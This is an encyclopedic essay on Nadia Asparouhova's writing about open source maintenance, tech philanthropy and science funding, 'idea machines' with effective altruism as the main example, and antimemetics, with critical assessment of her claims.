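# Nadia Asparouhova on idea machines and AI safety as an ideological movement

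## From open source maintenance to who pays for public goods

Nadia Asparouhova, who published her earlier work as Nadia Eghbal, is an essayist and researcher who studies how the technology industry turns beliefs into institutions. Her term "idea machine" describes a network of thinkers, operators and funders, centred on an ideology, that turns ideas into outcomes. She has also written about why some ideas do not spread easily, and about the disagreement in Silicon Valley over how much to fear artificial intelligence (AI). The two relevant movements are effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others the most, and AI safety, the field and surrounding community concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

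She studied the upkeep of free software before she turned to these subjects. She had worked in nonprofits, startups and venture capital before the Ford Foundation paid her to study open source code in 2016. She then spent almost two years at GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, and two at Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised internet protocols, before joining the newsletter company Substack. AGM recounts these moves in *Nadia Eghbal*, an interview about her 2020 book *Working in Public*. Since 2022 she has written mainly about the values and public ambitions of people who got rich in technology.

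### Free to copy, costly to maintain

Anyone may use, modify and republish open source code without paying, which makes it a public good. While working in venture capital, Asparouhova had watched startups raise tens of millions of dollars for products that consisted largely of such code, and she wondered who supported the people who wrote it. Friends steered her towards other topics because they assumed open source already had plenty of help. In *Roads and Bridges* (Eghbal, 2016), the study that Ford paid for, she argues that they were wrong.

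Her main example is OpenSSL, a free set of encryption tools that a group of security experts began in 1998. By 2014 two-thirds of web servers relied on it to protect passwords and card numbers. The foundation behind it never received more than $2,000 a year in donations. Consulting brought in more, though never $1 million, and much of that went to security testing and servers. The rest paid one full-time developer, Stephen Henson. In April 2014 engineers at two companies independently found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code since a 2011 update and let attackers read secret data from servers. The publicity brought in about $9,000 in a first round of donations, and later enough to pay four people for three years.

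The Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers* describes a smaller failure of the same kind. In 2013 RubyGems, a site that supplied code to companies such as Twitter and Airbnb, went offline for days because everyone who could fix a security hole had a full-time job elsewhere.

Companies tend not to pay for open source maintenance because doing so also benefits competitors who contribute nothing. Some projects avoid this problem because they are very small and need little upkeep, or because they are very large, like the operating system kernel Linux, whose foundation pays its creator a salary. Projects in between are big enough to exhaust a maintainer (the person who keeps a project working after its release) but too small for corporations to care about. But Eghbal held that money alone would not solve this, because open source depends more on people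 than on capital.

GitHub made this problem worse by making open source easier to take part in. Since 2008 it has given projects one standard way to receive changes, so a developer who learns to contribute to one can contribute to hundreds. It also brought in many programmers who build software from other people's components but can't repair those components themselves. They ask questions, report bugs and request features, and maintainers have to read all of it.

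In *Working in Public*, Asparouhova focused on that reader. An extra copy of a program costs practically nothing, but a user who writes in takes up some of the maintainer's limited time. Even an offer of help takes time, because someone must check the code and, if it is bad, explain the refusal. In Chokshi and Eghbal's *Learning from Open Source Communities* (2022), a podcast recorded for the book's launch, she pointed out that people who talk about an "attention economy" nearly always mean the consumer's attention, though the producer's is limited too. The anonymous *Notes on Eghbal, Working in Public* (2020) record a related point from the book, that most developers find coordination less rewarding than programming, so a project loses momentum as it needs more coordination.

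She sorts projects by whether their users and their contributors are growing in number:

| | High user growth | Low user growth |
|---|---|---|
| **High contributor growth** | Federation, such as Linux | Club, such as Astropy, a code library for astrophysicists |
| **Low contributor growth** | Stadium, such as Babel, a tool that translates newer JavaScript for older browsers | Toy, such as a programmer's private experiment |

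OpenSSL belongs with the stadiums, although Asparouhova wrote about it before she had the grid. Most of the web came to use it, but few users could write cryptography, so the growing audience produced almost no new contributors. Each new server depended on the same handful of people. A struggling federation can use votes or councils to settle disputes among its many contributors, but OpenSSL had hardly any contributors to govern. It needed either more paid hours from the few people who understood the code or fewer demands on them. Asparouhova leans towards cutting demands, and in her view code can be public without being open to everyone's participation. When Dwarkesh Patel, in *Nadia Asparouhova* (2022), asked whether more projects should close themselves to outside changes and feature requests, she agreed that many people would be happier.

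Heartbleed, however, is weak evidence for the claim that attention runs out first. OpenSSL was short of attention because it was short of money, and salaries for four developers eased both shortages. Her argument fits better where a popular package has one author, who alone knows the code and has the authority to say no. A grant can free that person from other work, but it cannot easily produce a second person with the same knowledge and authority.

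### Grants to individuals

Even when much depends on one person's time, American foundations have trouble paying that person directly. They earn their tax exemption by giving to registered nonprofits, so they have to fund individuals indirectly. In *Seed stage philanthropy*, Asparouhova gives two examples from her own life. The Compton Foundation gave her $36,000 after college but had to send it through her university, and the Ford Foundation had to treat her as a contractor, outside its grant budget.

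The Compton grant gave Asparouhova the idea of giving money away herself. Her Helium Grants were payments of $1,000 to $5,000, which she sent over PayPal, Venmo or TransferWise without a legal entity. In nearly two years she received more than 3,500 applications and funded 22 people in nine countries, whose work ranged from cancer research to weightlifting. Sponsors she had not approached contributed $25,000 of the money. She compared the grants to seed investment, in which investors write small cheques to very young companies, and she expected most to come to nothing and a couple to do extremely well.

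Some of her assumptions proved wrong. Many applicants told her that the validation mattered more to them than the cash. She had invited people to propose whatever they could not stop thinking about, but realised there were whole classes of proposal she would never fund, so she narrowed the programme to independent research. She had also meant to give the money with no strings attached, but later decided she wanted to follow what recipients did with it. Helium is therefore a weak test of whether small grants produce public goods. She thought its biggest effect might be on the donors who copied it.

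### Science as the test case

Much richer people were trying something similar in science. *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021*, which Asparouhova published in March 2022, divides the decade into three periods. She went through the decade's launches and interviewed people in the field.

Between 2011 and 2014, technologists who wanted faster science mostly founded companies or invested in them. From 2015 to 2017, founders with new fortunes built philanthropies around themselves. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $3 billion over ten years to fight disease, and Sam Altman gave $10 million to start a nonprofit research institute at Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran. OpenAI also began in 2015, as a nonprofit with a $1 billion pledge. After 2018, donors started to pool their money, hold workshops and publish arguments for a common cause. A community called "progress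 studies" formed around the question of how scientific and economic progress happens. In a footnote, Asparouhova compares its role to that of the rationalists, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and their web forum LessWrong in artificial intelligence. She says they supplied an intellectual foundation and made the work respectable.

Nearly everyone she interviewed pointed out that the US government spends more than $100 billion a year on research and development, while funding for the new ventures totaled several billion. The donors could not replace that money, so they hoped to change how the government spends it by showing that other methods worked.

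In *Early stage funding markets for science*, Asparouhova (2023) examined methods of funding science. In the summer of 2022 she interviewed funders, programme administrators and grant recipients, and she profiled 16 organisations and programmes, most of them under two years old. She concentrated on three ways of giving.

Rapid grants, usually for less than $1 million, cut the wait for a decision to weeks or a couple of months. An application to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take one to two years from preparation to decision. The Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and the scientist Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. The program went from idea to launch in ten days, made its first awards within 48 hours and gave out $50 million in 260 grants that year.

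Scout programmes let well-connected people in a field choose who gets funded, typically giving each scout $100,000 to $200,000 to allocate. A focused research organisation is a team with $25 million to $75 million and five to ten years to build one thing, such as a dataset or a laboratory tool, that no company could sell soon enough and no academic would get much credit for. E11 Bio, for example, is building technology to map the circuits of the brain. These tools raise the same maintenance problem as open source software, and Asparouhova notes that nobody has made clear provision for looking after them once a team disbands.

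She found that these funders think differently about risk as well as speed. Conventional peer review tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. Several of the new programmes will back a proposal if a single reviewer strongly supports it, and they expect many failures. She concluded that a "seed stage" market for science had begun to form, that it cost less to run than ordinary grantmaking, and that it paid for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

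Her interviews cannot establish that last claim, which is the important one. She spoke to people who ran the programmes or had received their money, and almost all were enthusiastic. In a Fast Grants survey, 64% of responding recipients said the work would not have happened without the grant. Impetus Grants, a rapid programme for research on ageing, estimated that about 27% of its first-round projects could not have found traditional funding. Both figures are estimates by interested parties, and they measure slightly different things. Neither includes the scientists who applied and were rejected. Sabrina Howell's study of early-stage grants from the US Department of Energy, which Asparouhova cites, did compare winners with applicants who ranked just below them, and found that a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. Nobody had yet made that comparison for the programmes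 in her report, and she says their long-term effect is unknown.

The Future Fund, whose scouts gave away money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped work before its results were clear, when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. More than half its scouts had made no grants in their first three months, though others had spent their whole budgets. Asparouhova kept her conclusions and added a note that the fund's methods were still worth learning from. That is a reasonable judgement of the methods, but it leaves out the risk of relying on one man's fortune to fund a grant programme.

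Several people hoped to change the government by example, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how this would happen. Figures from the Good Science Project are discouraging. The National Science Foundation's two programmes for small, quick awards together stayed below 3% of its budget even in 2020, when one of them grew more than tenfold because of the pandemic, and their share has since been shrinking. The Good Science Project wants reform too, and lobbies for more efficient grantmaking with backing from Collison and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research*.

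### Who paid for the research

Some of Asparouhova's money came from the kind of funder she studies. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported the 2023 report. It was also the main funder of three organisations the report profiles: E11 Bio, Cultivarium and Convergent Research, the incubator that sets up focused research organisations. Her wider project on the tech elite started with a grant from Emergent Ventures, which Cowen runs and which began with $1 million from Peter Thiel's foundation. She also lists Cosmos Ventures on her project page as sponsor of a seminar she co-organised in 2024. Stripe Press, an arm of Collison's company, published *Working in Public*.

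She disclosed the Schmidt support and the Emergent Ventures grant in the 2023 report, and nothing suggests that a funder altered a finding. The funding more likely affected whom she could meet and which questions felt natural. She told Patel that most writing on philanthropy is critical of wealth and that she is not. That sympathy probably helped her get access to people, but it also makes the shortage of dissatisfied people in her interviews matter more.

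### Wealth cohorts

Asparouhova explains the new style of giving with a theory of wealth cohorts, groups of people who grew rich in the same boom and share a view of how to change society. She argues that people in a new industry get rich in a different way from those before them, learn the same lesson as their peers about what works, and apply it to public life some years later. As evidence for the delay, she cites Facebook's early owners, who became active donors several years after it went public in 2012, and people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency in 2017, who began funding science around the start of the 2020s.

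The oldest of Asparouhova's three modern cohorts made its money in finance and early computing, and trusts measurement, efficiency and international institutions. The startup founders of the 2010s had seen unproven young people overturn industries, so they look for exceptional talent and bypass established bodies to fund it. People who got rich from crypto prefer to design tools and incentives that let anyone take part, without an institution choosing the best people. Asparouhova was cautious about crypto, which had little track record. VitaDAO, an online collective that pools members' money for research on ageing, had funded two projects by January 2022.

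In *Silicon Valley's Civil War* (2023), an essay for the magazine Tablet, she described the two older cohorts as being in conflict. One is the "Davos" elite, named after the Swiss town that hosts the World Economic Forum. It includes financiers, management consultants and early technology figures such as Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. She argues that they treat social improvement as a consulting problem and think of themselves as citizens of the world. She says their foundations did real good, crediting Gates's with reviving malaria research, but that they lost sight of their own country. The other is a newer elite, including Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and Thiel, who prize talent over credentials and distrust institutions. She denies that the conflict is simply left against right. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, shares much of the newer group's outlook and calls himself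 a lifelong Democrat.

This grouping doesn't fit well with where the money came from. Andreessen made his name and first fortune with Netscape, which went public in 1995, three years before eBay. Thiel and Musk made much of their early money in 2002, when eBay bought PayPal. By date and industry, all three belong with Omidyar. Their later investments could place them in the startup boom, but Omidyar and Gates lived through that boom too.

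Other cases are also hard to classify. Patel brought up Jeff Bezos, who left a hedge fund to found Amazon in the 1990s. Asparouhova agreed that Bezos spans two generations but assigned him to the startup elite because of how he now behaves, citing his criticism of mainstream institutions and the high salaries he offers star scientists. In the same conversation, she placed Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire, with finance because she considered EA's way of thinking closer to Wall Street's. Yet one of EA's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook. And the Hypothesis Fund, which gives scientists $300,000 each to pass on to other scientists, is typical of the newer style, with Gates and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman among its backers.

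If donors are sorted into cohorts by their conduct, the cohorts cannot explain that conduct. Asparouhova partly concedes this in the 2022 study, where she writes that funders divide by their theory of change and not by where they work. On this reading, the cohorts are a useful description of three styles of giving, but the claim that a particular boom produces a particular style needs separate evidence.

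A few famous donors might be enough evidence if the question is only where a field's money comes from. A 2022 analysis of tax filings by Louis Shekhtman and colleagues, which Asparouhova uses in the 2023 report, found that 200 funders gave two-thirds of all philanthropic money for science over the previous decade. When funding is that concentrated, half a dozen new donors can change a field. But they can't show how a whole generation gives, because that generation also includes everyone who grew rich from startups and gave to their old university or to nobody. To test the theory, a researcher would have to list everyone whose fortune passed some threshold in each boom, record its source, and have someone who did not know the source classify the gifts. Asparouhova's interviews and prominent examples can suggest a pattern like this one but cannot show how common it is.

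Her own findings also support a simpler explanation. The early-stage science funders know each other, give to the same projects and copy programmes that seem to work, and the pandemic gave them all the same reason to hurry at once. Friends with a shared cause would give in similar ways whichever boom had made them rich.

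## Idea machines, with effective altruism as the model

In *Idea machines* (May 2022), Asparouhova turns from the donors to the causes that bring them together. She describes how a belief becomes a set of working projects, with effective altruism (EA) as her main example. She is not an effective altruist and does not share the movement's ethos, but she admired its organisation. She thought EA was better than any other group in technology at attracting people, choosing causes and directing time and money towards them.

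### How the parts fit together

An idea machine starts with an ideology distinctive enough to draw people together. They form a community and begin to generate ideas. They then agree on an agenda, Asparouhova's word for a statement of how to put the ideology into practice. Without one, she writes, a community is just a group of like-minded people. One or more funders then pay for the agenda, and may also contribute their own skills. She compares money to fuel because work on the agenda can't start without it.

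Members who want to do more than talk can become operators, who run the projects that produce outcomes, or scene builders, who keep the community going, develop the agenda and recruit. Both may help set up support organisations, which strengthen the group's values and spread good practice. Asparouhova says less about what happens when these later parts are missing. Presumably, a machine without operators would produce plans but no results, and one without scene builders would have to hire everyone it needed.

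Effective altruism has all the parts of an idea machine. Its ideology draws on rationalism and on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act produces the most welfare. Its community developed at Oxford University and on LessWrong. Early support came from the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford and from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky started after working in hedge funds.

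The main funders arrived in the early 2010s. Cari Tuna, a former journalist, had read *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues for giving to the very poor. She and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, met Karnofsky and began giving through their foundation, Good Ventures. They also helped create the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended more than $170 million in grants for causes that included pandemic preparedness and animal welfare, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a study based on interviews in three areas of EA's work.

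Taillandier and colleagues also describe how EA sets its agenda. Its organisations typically rank causes by the size of the problem, the chance of making progress on it and how little others are already doing about it. This method turns a vague wish to do good into a list of things to fund, and people who disagree with the list can dispute the ranking.

A newcomer to EA can pledge a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, go to a conference, or start an organisation. Asparouhova sees this range of commitments as one of EA's great strengths. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023) is more suspicious, describing recruitment as a funnel and the movement's public face as different from its core. If so, someone who joins to buy mosquito nets may not know at first what the people nearer the centre care about most.

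The people who join EA are also rather alike. In the surveys that Taillandier and colleagues cite, EAs are mostly white men aged 25 to 34. More than 90% have a higher-education degree, and 46% are vegan. This fits Asparouhova's forecast that EA, because it is so morally opinionated, would behave like a "club" that keeps its members but never becomes the dominant way to give.

### Incomplete machines and near misses

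Asparouhova listed six younger machines. Two were Schmidt Futures and progress studies, and a third was Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which she nicknamed "EA (SBF's Version)". "Public goods funding" was a group of methods that people around the cryptocurrency Ethereum had devised to pay for shared resources. Bentoism was a philosophy from the Kickstarter co-founder Yancey Strickler, who wanted people to weigh their future and collective interests alongside their immediate ones. "It's Time to Build" took its name from a 2020 essay by Marc Andreessen. She called all six small and "toylike", and assessed three of them in some detail:

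| | Progress studies | Schmidt Futures | It's Time to Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideology** | Yes | Little time spent on it | Yes |
| **Community** | Yes | Little time spent on it | None easy to identify |
| **Agenda** | Not yet | Yes | Unclear |
| **Support** | A few early organisations, such as the magazine Works in Progress | Excellent | A talk show and an online magazine |
| **Projects** | One exception, the Institute for Progress, a policy group | Several, including focused research organisations | Startups |

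People in progress studies agreed about what mattered but had hardly begun to act on it. Schmidt Futures had the opposite problem. It could find and pay operators, but gave outsiders little to believe in or join. Identifying such gaps is the most practical use of the framework, since each group can then see what to work on next.

Asparouhova separates idea machines from three things that resemble them. A movement, in her narrow sense, pursues one specific outcome and winds down if it succeeds. Her examples are climate change and YIMBYism, the campaign to allow more housing. A paradigm shift is a broad change in norms that nobody leads, such as web3, the attempt to rebuild the internet around crypto. Personal philanthropy can be large without having an ideology that others could adopt. She put Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk in this last group, at least for now.

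Asparouhova's distinction between personal philanthropy and idea machines is hard to apply consistently. She counts Schmidt Futures as an idea machine and leaves Bezos out, even though by her own account Schmidt Futures spent little effort on a philosophy or a community. She admits in a footnote that she finds it difficult to explain why It's Time to Build is more than a venture capital firm. She argues that Andreessen held his "builder" ideology before he expressed it through investments. The classification therefore depends on a donor's convictions, which are much harder to observe than a conference or a list of grants.

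### What foundations used to do

For most of the 20th century, Americans turned ideas into public projects through foundations. Asparouhova starts with John D. Rockefeller, who popularised foundations in the 1910s and expected them to attract people as able as those in business. Rockefeller asked for a federal charter and proposed that foundations last only 50 or 100 years. The proposal failed, and foundations formed under state law could last forever.

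By the 1950s foundations were influential enough that Congress investigated whether they were manipulating public opinion. René Wormser, the investigating committee's lawyer, called them a "cartel" that threatened to direct the country's intellectual life. The 1969 Tax Reform Act later required foundations to report publicly, spend a minimum amount each year and obey strict limits on political activity. Asparouhova gives the minimum as 5% of the endowment, though Congress only settled on that figure in 1976. She argues that idea machines moved elsewhere because the Act made foundations a poor home for them.

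The law cannot have mattered as much as she suggests. The John M. Olin Foundation spent decades after 1969 paying for law-and-economics programmes at American universities and supporting the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. It was an ordinary foundation, yet it had an ideology, an agenda and operators. Good Ventures, which pays for much of EA, is also an ordinary foundation.

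Her better explanation is that a foundation can outlive its donor and end up serving the people who run it. She gave Patel the example of the Ford Foundation, which Henry Ford set up largely for tax reasons. It later had a board full of people Ford would never have chosen, and his grandson resigned in frustration. An idea machine has less of this problem because it lasts only as long as people believe in its ideology. It can also use scouts to back people where they already are, instead of hiring them. Asparouhova concedes that foundations are better at keeping institutional memory and making long commitments, since an endowment frees them from constant fundraising.

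### Is there one best way to give?

Asparouhova regards philanthropy as a marketplace of ideas for public goods, paid for with private money. People want different things, so nobody expects one startup or newspaper to suit everyone, and she thinks the same is true of giving. She reads EA as implying that people can discover an objectively best way to solve complex social problems. She thinks no school of thought could do that, because everyone has a different vision of a better world.

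She also borrows a distinction from Peter Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy. A gift has instrumental value if it gets results, and expressive value if it lets the donor act on their own commitments. Someone might give to the hospice that cared for their mother even though they know the money would save more lives elsewhere. EA judges gifts almost entirely by their results. Asparouhova writes that if she had to donate wherever GiveWell told her to, she might as well pay more tax.

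Ordinary usage partly supports her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people disagree about what counts as a public purpose, and that most of them consider a gift philanthropic if it is meant to benefit others. But EA claims that some gifts do much more good than others, and that can be true even if a gift to the hospice is good philanthropy.

Some EA readers replied that Asparouhova had partly misunderstood them. They said that a person can give some of their money by EA's standards and some to the arts, for instance, though they did not all agree on how far such pluralism goes. EAs are also less sure of their answers than she implies. In 2012, Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of the value of deworming treatments after reviewers found serious errors in the underlying figures. One EA told Taillandier and colleagues that expected-value estimates were "kind of like magic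 numbers". The same study found two opposing ideals of philanthropy within EA, one of radical change through technological breakthroughs and the other of steady progress under expert management.

Still, splitting your donations is a much weaker kind of pluralism than the one she wants. When Ben Yeoh, in a podcast interview of June 2022, asked which causes outside EA she rated highly, she said her opinion didn't matter much. She was agnostic about what people did with their money, did not know what "good" meant, and mostly wanted more people to try things. (She also told Yeoh that, if she had to choose, she would call EA underrated.)

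The comparison with startups is the weakest part of Asparouhova's argument. A startup that makes something useless runs out of customers, but a donor can fund a useless charity for decades because the people it is supposed to help are not the ones paying. EA uses measurement to try to supply the feedback that customers would otherwise give, and a plural market needs some such feedback too. Asparouhova accepts that donors can carry out a project well or badly, so she has no reason to object to measurement once someone has chosen a goal. The remaining dispute is whether evidence can also show that a donor should prefer mosquito nets to an opera house.

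### Why there were so few, and whether more would help

Yeoh told Asparouhova that the essay had not clearly explained why EA had so little competition if idea machines are so useful. She replied that the reason might simply be money. Until recently, she said, anyone with a public project that didn't work as a startup had to persuade either EA or Peter Thiel to fund it. Now there were more rich people and more kinds of them, partly because of crypto and the shares that technology companies give their employees.

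She supports this with the histories of three ideas. Charter cities, new cities with their own laws, began among Thiel's projects as seasteading, or settlement at sea. The idea failed to gain support in EA, made little progress for some years, and then found supporters in progress studies. Metascience, the study of how to improve science, had a community but no money, and it developed faster once Schmidt Futures and progress studies took an interest. "Tools for thought", an effort to invent better ways of thinking with computers, had talented people and a philosophy but still lacked a reliable funder.

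These cases show that good ideas stall without money, but money does not always produce an idea machine. Patel pointed out that energy deregulation had made many Texans very rich without starting a comparable wave of giving. Asparouhova agreed, and said that the wealthy turn to public life when something threatens their power, as the tech backlash of the 2010s did in Silicon Valley. Her fuller explanation therefore requires the wealthy to have a motive as well as money. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* approaches the question from the EA side. It asks critics what an "Alt-EA" would look like, and raises the possibility that they have not built one because they do not much care about promoting welfare in general. Another reason may be that EA absorbs its competitors. Patel compared it to a polytheistic religion that adopts other people's gods, since anyone with a new cause can lobby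 to have it added to the list. Asparouhova advised those people to start something of their own.

Asparouhova knew that a world full of idea machines might worry people. In the bad version, everyone becomes "an e-serf of a billionaire with an agenda". She replies that competition among funders helps the person with the idea, because an operator who can choose from ten funders doesn't have to beg from two. Founders benefited in the same way when venture capital spread.

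That answer works well for operators, but it hardly changes the public's position. If ten billionaires have ten plans for a city's schools, the parents have no more say than they had under one. Rival funders might check each other's worst ideas, but only when they care about the same issue and disagree about it. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, Blunt argues that EA is naive about the abuse of power and too comfortable with unaccountable power as long as it gets results. The same objection applies to idea machines in general, and Asparouhova's account of donors makes it harder to dismiss. She told Patel, without meaning it as a criticism, that she did not think philanthropy was really about altruism and that elites enter public life largely to keep control of their power.

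Her history of foundations also counts against her optimism here. Congress passed the 1969 Act in response to this worry, and some of its rules let the public see where the money went. Many technology donors now give through limited liability companies, which can fund businesses and political work as well as charities. These companies do not have to publish their grants or pay out a minimum each year.

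### Bankman-Fried and the missing safeguard

Asparouhova thought EA had shown some signs of stagnation in the late 2010s, and wrote that Bankman-Fried had "breathed new life into the machine". FTX collapsed six months later. Others had been impressed too. That August, Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) described a grassroots movement that had turned into an arm of "Big Philanthropy", with billionaire megadonors and six-figure salaries. Mounk writes in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that most of EA's core institutions had come to rely on Bankman-Fried's giving. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founding philosophers, served on the Future Fund's board until 2022.

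Bankman-Fried had been moving FTX customers' money to Alameda, a trading firm he controlled. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). He had argued that his investments were sound and that people would eventually have got their money back. The judges answered that he committed fraud as soon as he moved the money, however strongly he believed he might return it.

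Asparouhova could not have known about the fraud, but her framework can be faulted for treating money as fuel without accounting for where it comes from or what happens if it stops. She acknowledged the second problem after the collapse, telling Patel that relying on a single funder had been a serious risk. She also thought EA had enough committed members to carry on even if all its leaders disappeared. EA did carry on, but it had Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune as well as its members' commitment, so its survival is weak evidence of which mattered more.

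When Asparouhova grouped Bankman-Fried with finance, in the part of that interview headed "SBF was Davos elite", she was only partly relying on hindsight. In a footnote to the May essay, she had already traced EA's obsession with outcomes to management consulting and investment banking, and written that it had more in common with McKinsey than with technology. Bankman-Fried had also worked at the trading firm Jane Street. But in May she had treated the Future Fund as one of the new machines that fresh technology wealth was making possible, and she placed its founder in the older elite only after the crash. Neither label explains what went wrong, which was that Bankman-Fried controlled other people's money and nobody was in a position to stop him from taking it.

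### The six examples since 2022

The Future Fund was the only one of Asparouhova's six machines to end so abruptly. Schmidt Futures had never built much of a community, but its people and methods carried over into two new organisations. In 2024 Eric and Wendy Schmidt put much of their science funding into Schmidt Sciences, and Tom Kalil, a senior figure at Schmidt Futures, started Renaissance Philanthropy to help other donors set up similar programmes.

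Progress studies came closest to filling its gaps. Asparouhova told Patel in late 2022 that it was probably the largest growing contender. It already had the Institute for Progress, and has since gained fellowships and a regular conference. It's Time to Build grew in a way she did not expect, since she had predicted that its lack of a community would limit its cultural influence. Its online magazine soon closed, but Andreessen's firm raised $600 million in 2024 for companies working in the national interest, and Andreessen became a prominent voice in politics.

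The two machines that depended least on one rich patron had more modest results. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, ran several rounds of "retroactive" funding, which pays people for useful work they have already done. Bentoism remained small, and Strickler moved on to Metalabel, a platform for groups that release creative work together. The six examples suggest that a wealthy backer matters more than a complete set of parts, but they cannot establish this because they are few and one observer picked them for looking promising.

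By 2026, money was no longer the obvious shortage. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, expects hundreds of billions of dollars in new philanthropic money from the AI boom. When she wrote, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion, and the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a response to her essay, estimates likely spending at around $50 billion a year, which would raise total American giving by about 8%, and warns that too few projects are ready to use it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* suggests that a minimum standard for spending the money well could be to replace recent US government cuts of roughly $40 billion a year.

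If these forecasts are right, agendas and operators are now the scarce parts, and developing them takes longer than giving away a fortune. The new money would also come largely from two companies, whereas Asparouhova was optimistic because there were many different kinds of rich people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares some of the worry she had set aside. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

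## Antimemetics: why some ideas resist spreading

An idea machine can only start if people spread its ideology. Asparouhova's *Antimemetics: Why Some Ideas Resist Spreading* (2025) is about ideas that people consider important but still forget or keep to themselves. She had come across one in her work on open source: experienced programmers knew that many popular projects had only one or two maintainers, but few people outside their circle did. In a16z crypto's podcast *The antimemetics (and memetics) of making ideas happen*, Asparouhova told interviewer Sonal Chokshi that she thought of the new book as "Working in Private", a companion to *Working in Public*.

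### Memes, antimemes and the grid

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that copies itself from mind to mind, such as a saying, a custom or a tune. Asparouhova uses the word in this older sense, which covers much more than the joke pictures now called memes. An antimeme is an idea that matters but that people find hard to notice, remember or pass on.

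She took the term from qntm, the pen name of the software developer Sam Hughes. In the late 2000s qntm wrote an entry for the SCP wiki, a site where contributors invent paranormal objects. People can examine and describe the object in this entry, but they forget what they learned when they walk away. The idea grew into a novel, *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, about an agency whose staff cannot remember the creatures they fight. A former colleague recommended it to Asparouhova in 2021. She had recently worked at Substack and could see people moving their more interesting thoughts out of public view. In Metalabel's *Exploring "Antimemetics" with author Nadia Asparouhova*, she says she kept her notes for three years before she found a publisher, the Dark Forest Collective, which Yancey Strickler founded.

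Her grid sorts ideas by how easily they spread and how much they matter:

| | Spreads easily | Spreads with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Supermeme, such as war or climate change | Antimeme, such as a taboo |
| **Low impact** | Meme, such as a viral video | Noise, such as who won a state legislative race in 1838 |

In *Antimemetics by Nadia Asparouhova*, Shivar mentions the 1838 election when describing the grid. In interviews, Asparouhova usually describes impact as how consequential an idea seems to the person who has it, which can differ a good deal from how consequential it is.

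### Why people don't pass ideas on

Asparouhova explains how ideas spread by comparing them to diseases. Some people are immune to an idea and reject it at once. Others catch it but infect nobody, or carry it for years before they mention it. She says that to find out why an idea has stalled, you have to look at what each person in a network did with it.

People may not spread an idea because they find it too unpleasant or too much effort to think about. Asparouhova's example is writing a will, which can require a couple to imagine dying at the same moment. She told Samuel Arbesman, in Lux Capital's *Nadia Asparouhova on ANTIMEMETICS*, that giving away a fortune is somewhat similar. Working out a strategy is hard, and someone with $50 million can compare themselves with a billionaire and conclude that their own money is too little to bother with.

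Other ideas are just dull, like the terms of service that people accept and never think about again. People remember taboos but fear what will happen if they speak about them. Some information is dangerous to share, so Asparouhova doesn't think every antimeme should spread. Congdon's review mentions that she draws on Ethan Watters's *Crazy Like Us*, which suggests that publicity about anorexia can help to spread it.

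Several antimemes can also combine into what she calls an anti-memeplex. She models this on a bureaucracy, where so many procedures run at once that nobody understands the whole or can face trying to change it. She gives healthcare reform and scientific publishing as examples.

She says that in all these cases people hold the idea back because they see it as highly consequential. This explains taboos well but doesn't fit terms of service at all. When Chokshi suggested that people overlook some things that are not especially consequential, Asparouhova agreed. She therefore uses one word for both ideas that people withhold and ideas that people forget.

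Her favourite example of forgetting is daylight saving time. Most Americans want to stop changing their clocks, and she told Arbesman that abolition has unanimous support in Congress, yet everyone loses interest a couple of days after each change. But disagreement and a bad experience explain the delay at least as well as forgetting does. In 2022 the Senate passed a bill by unanimous consent to make summer time permanent, but the House did not pass it. People who dislike changing the clocks disagree about which time to keep. Congress had also tried year-round summer time in January 1974, and gave it up before the next winter after complaints about dark mornings.

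### What group chats do to ideas

Asparouhova argues that by the late 2010s, an opinion that spread too far could harm the person who posted it. People began to save their best thoughts for group chats and newsletters, and the pandemic sped this up. In 2019, Strickler compared the internet to a "dark forest", after the novel by Liu Cixin in which civilisations hide because any that reveals itself may be destroyed. Asparouhova uses "group chat" to mean any small group, online or offline, whose members share a lot of context.

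She compares such groups to the layers of sand and gravel in a water filter. Members test an idea on each other and refine it, then someone tries it on another group. If nobody there objects, people start to treat it as safe to discuss, and eventually it reaches the public.

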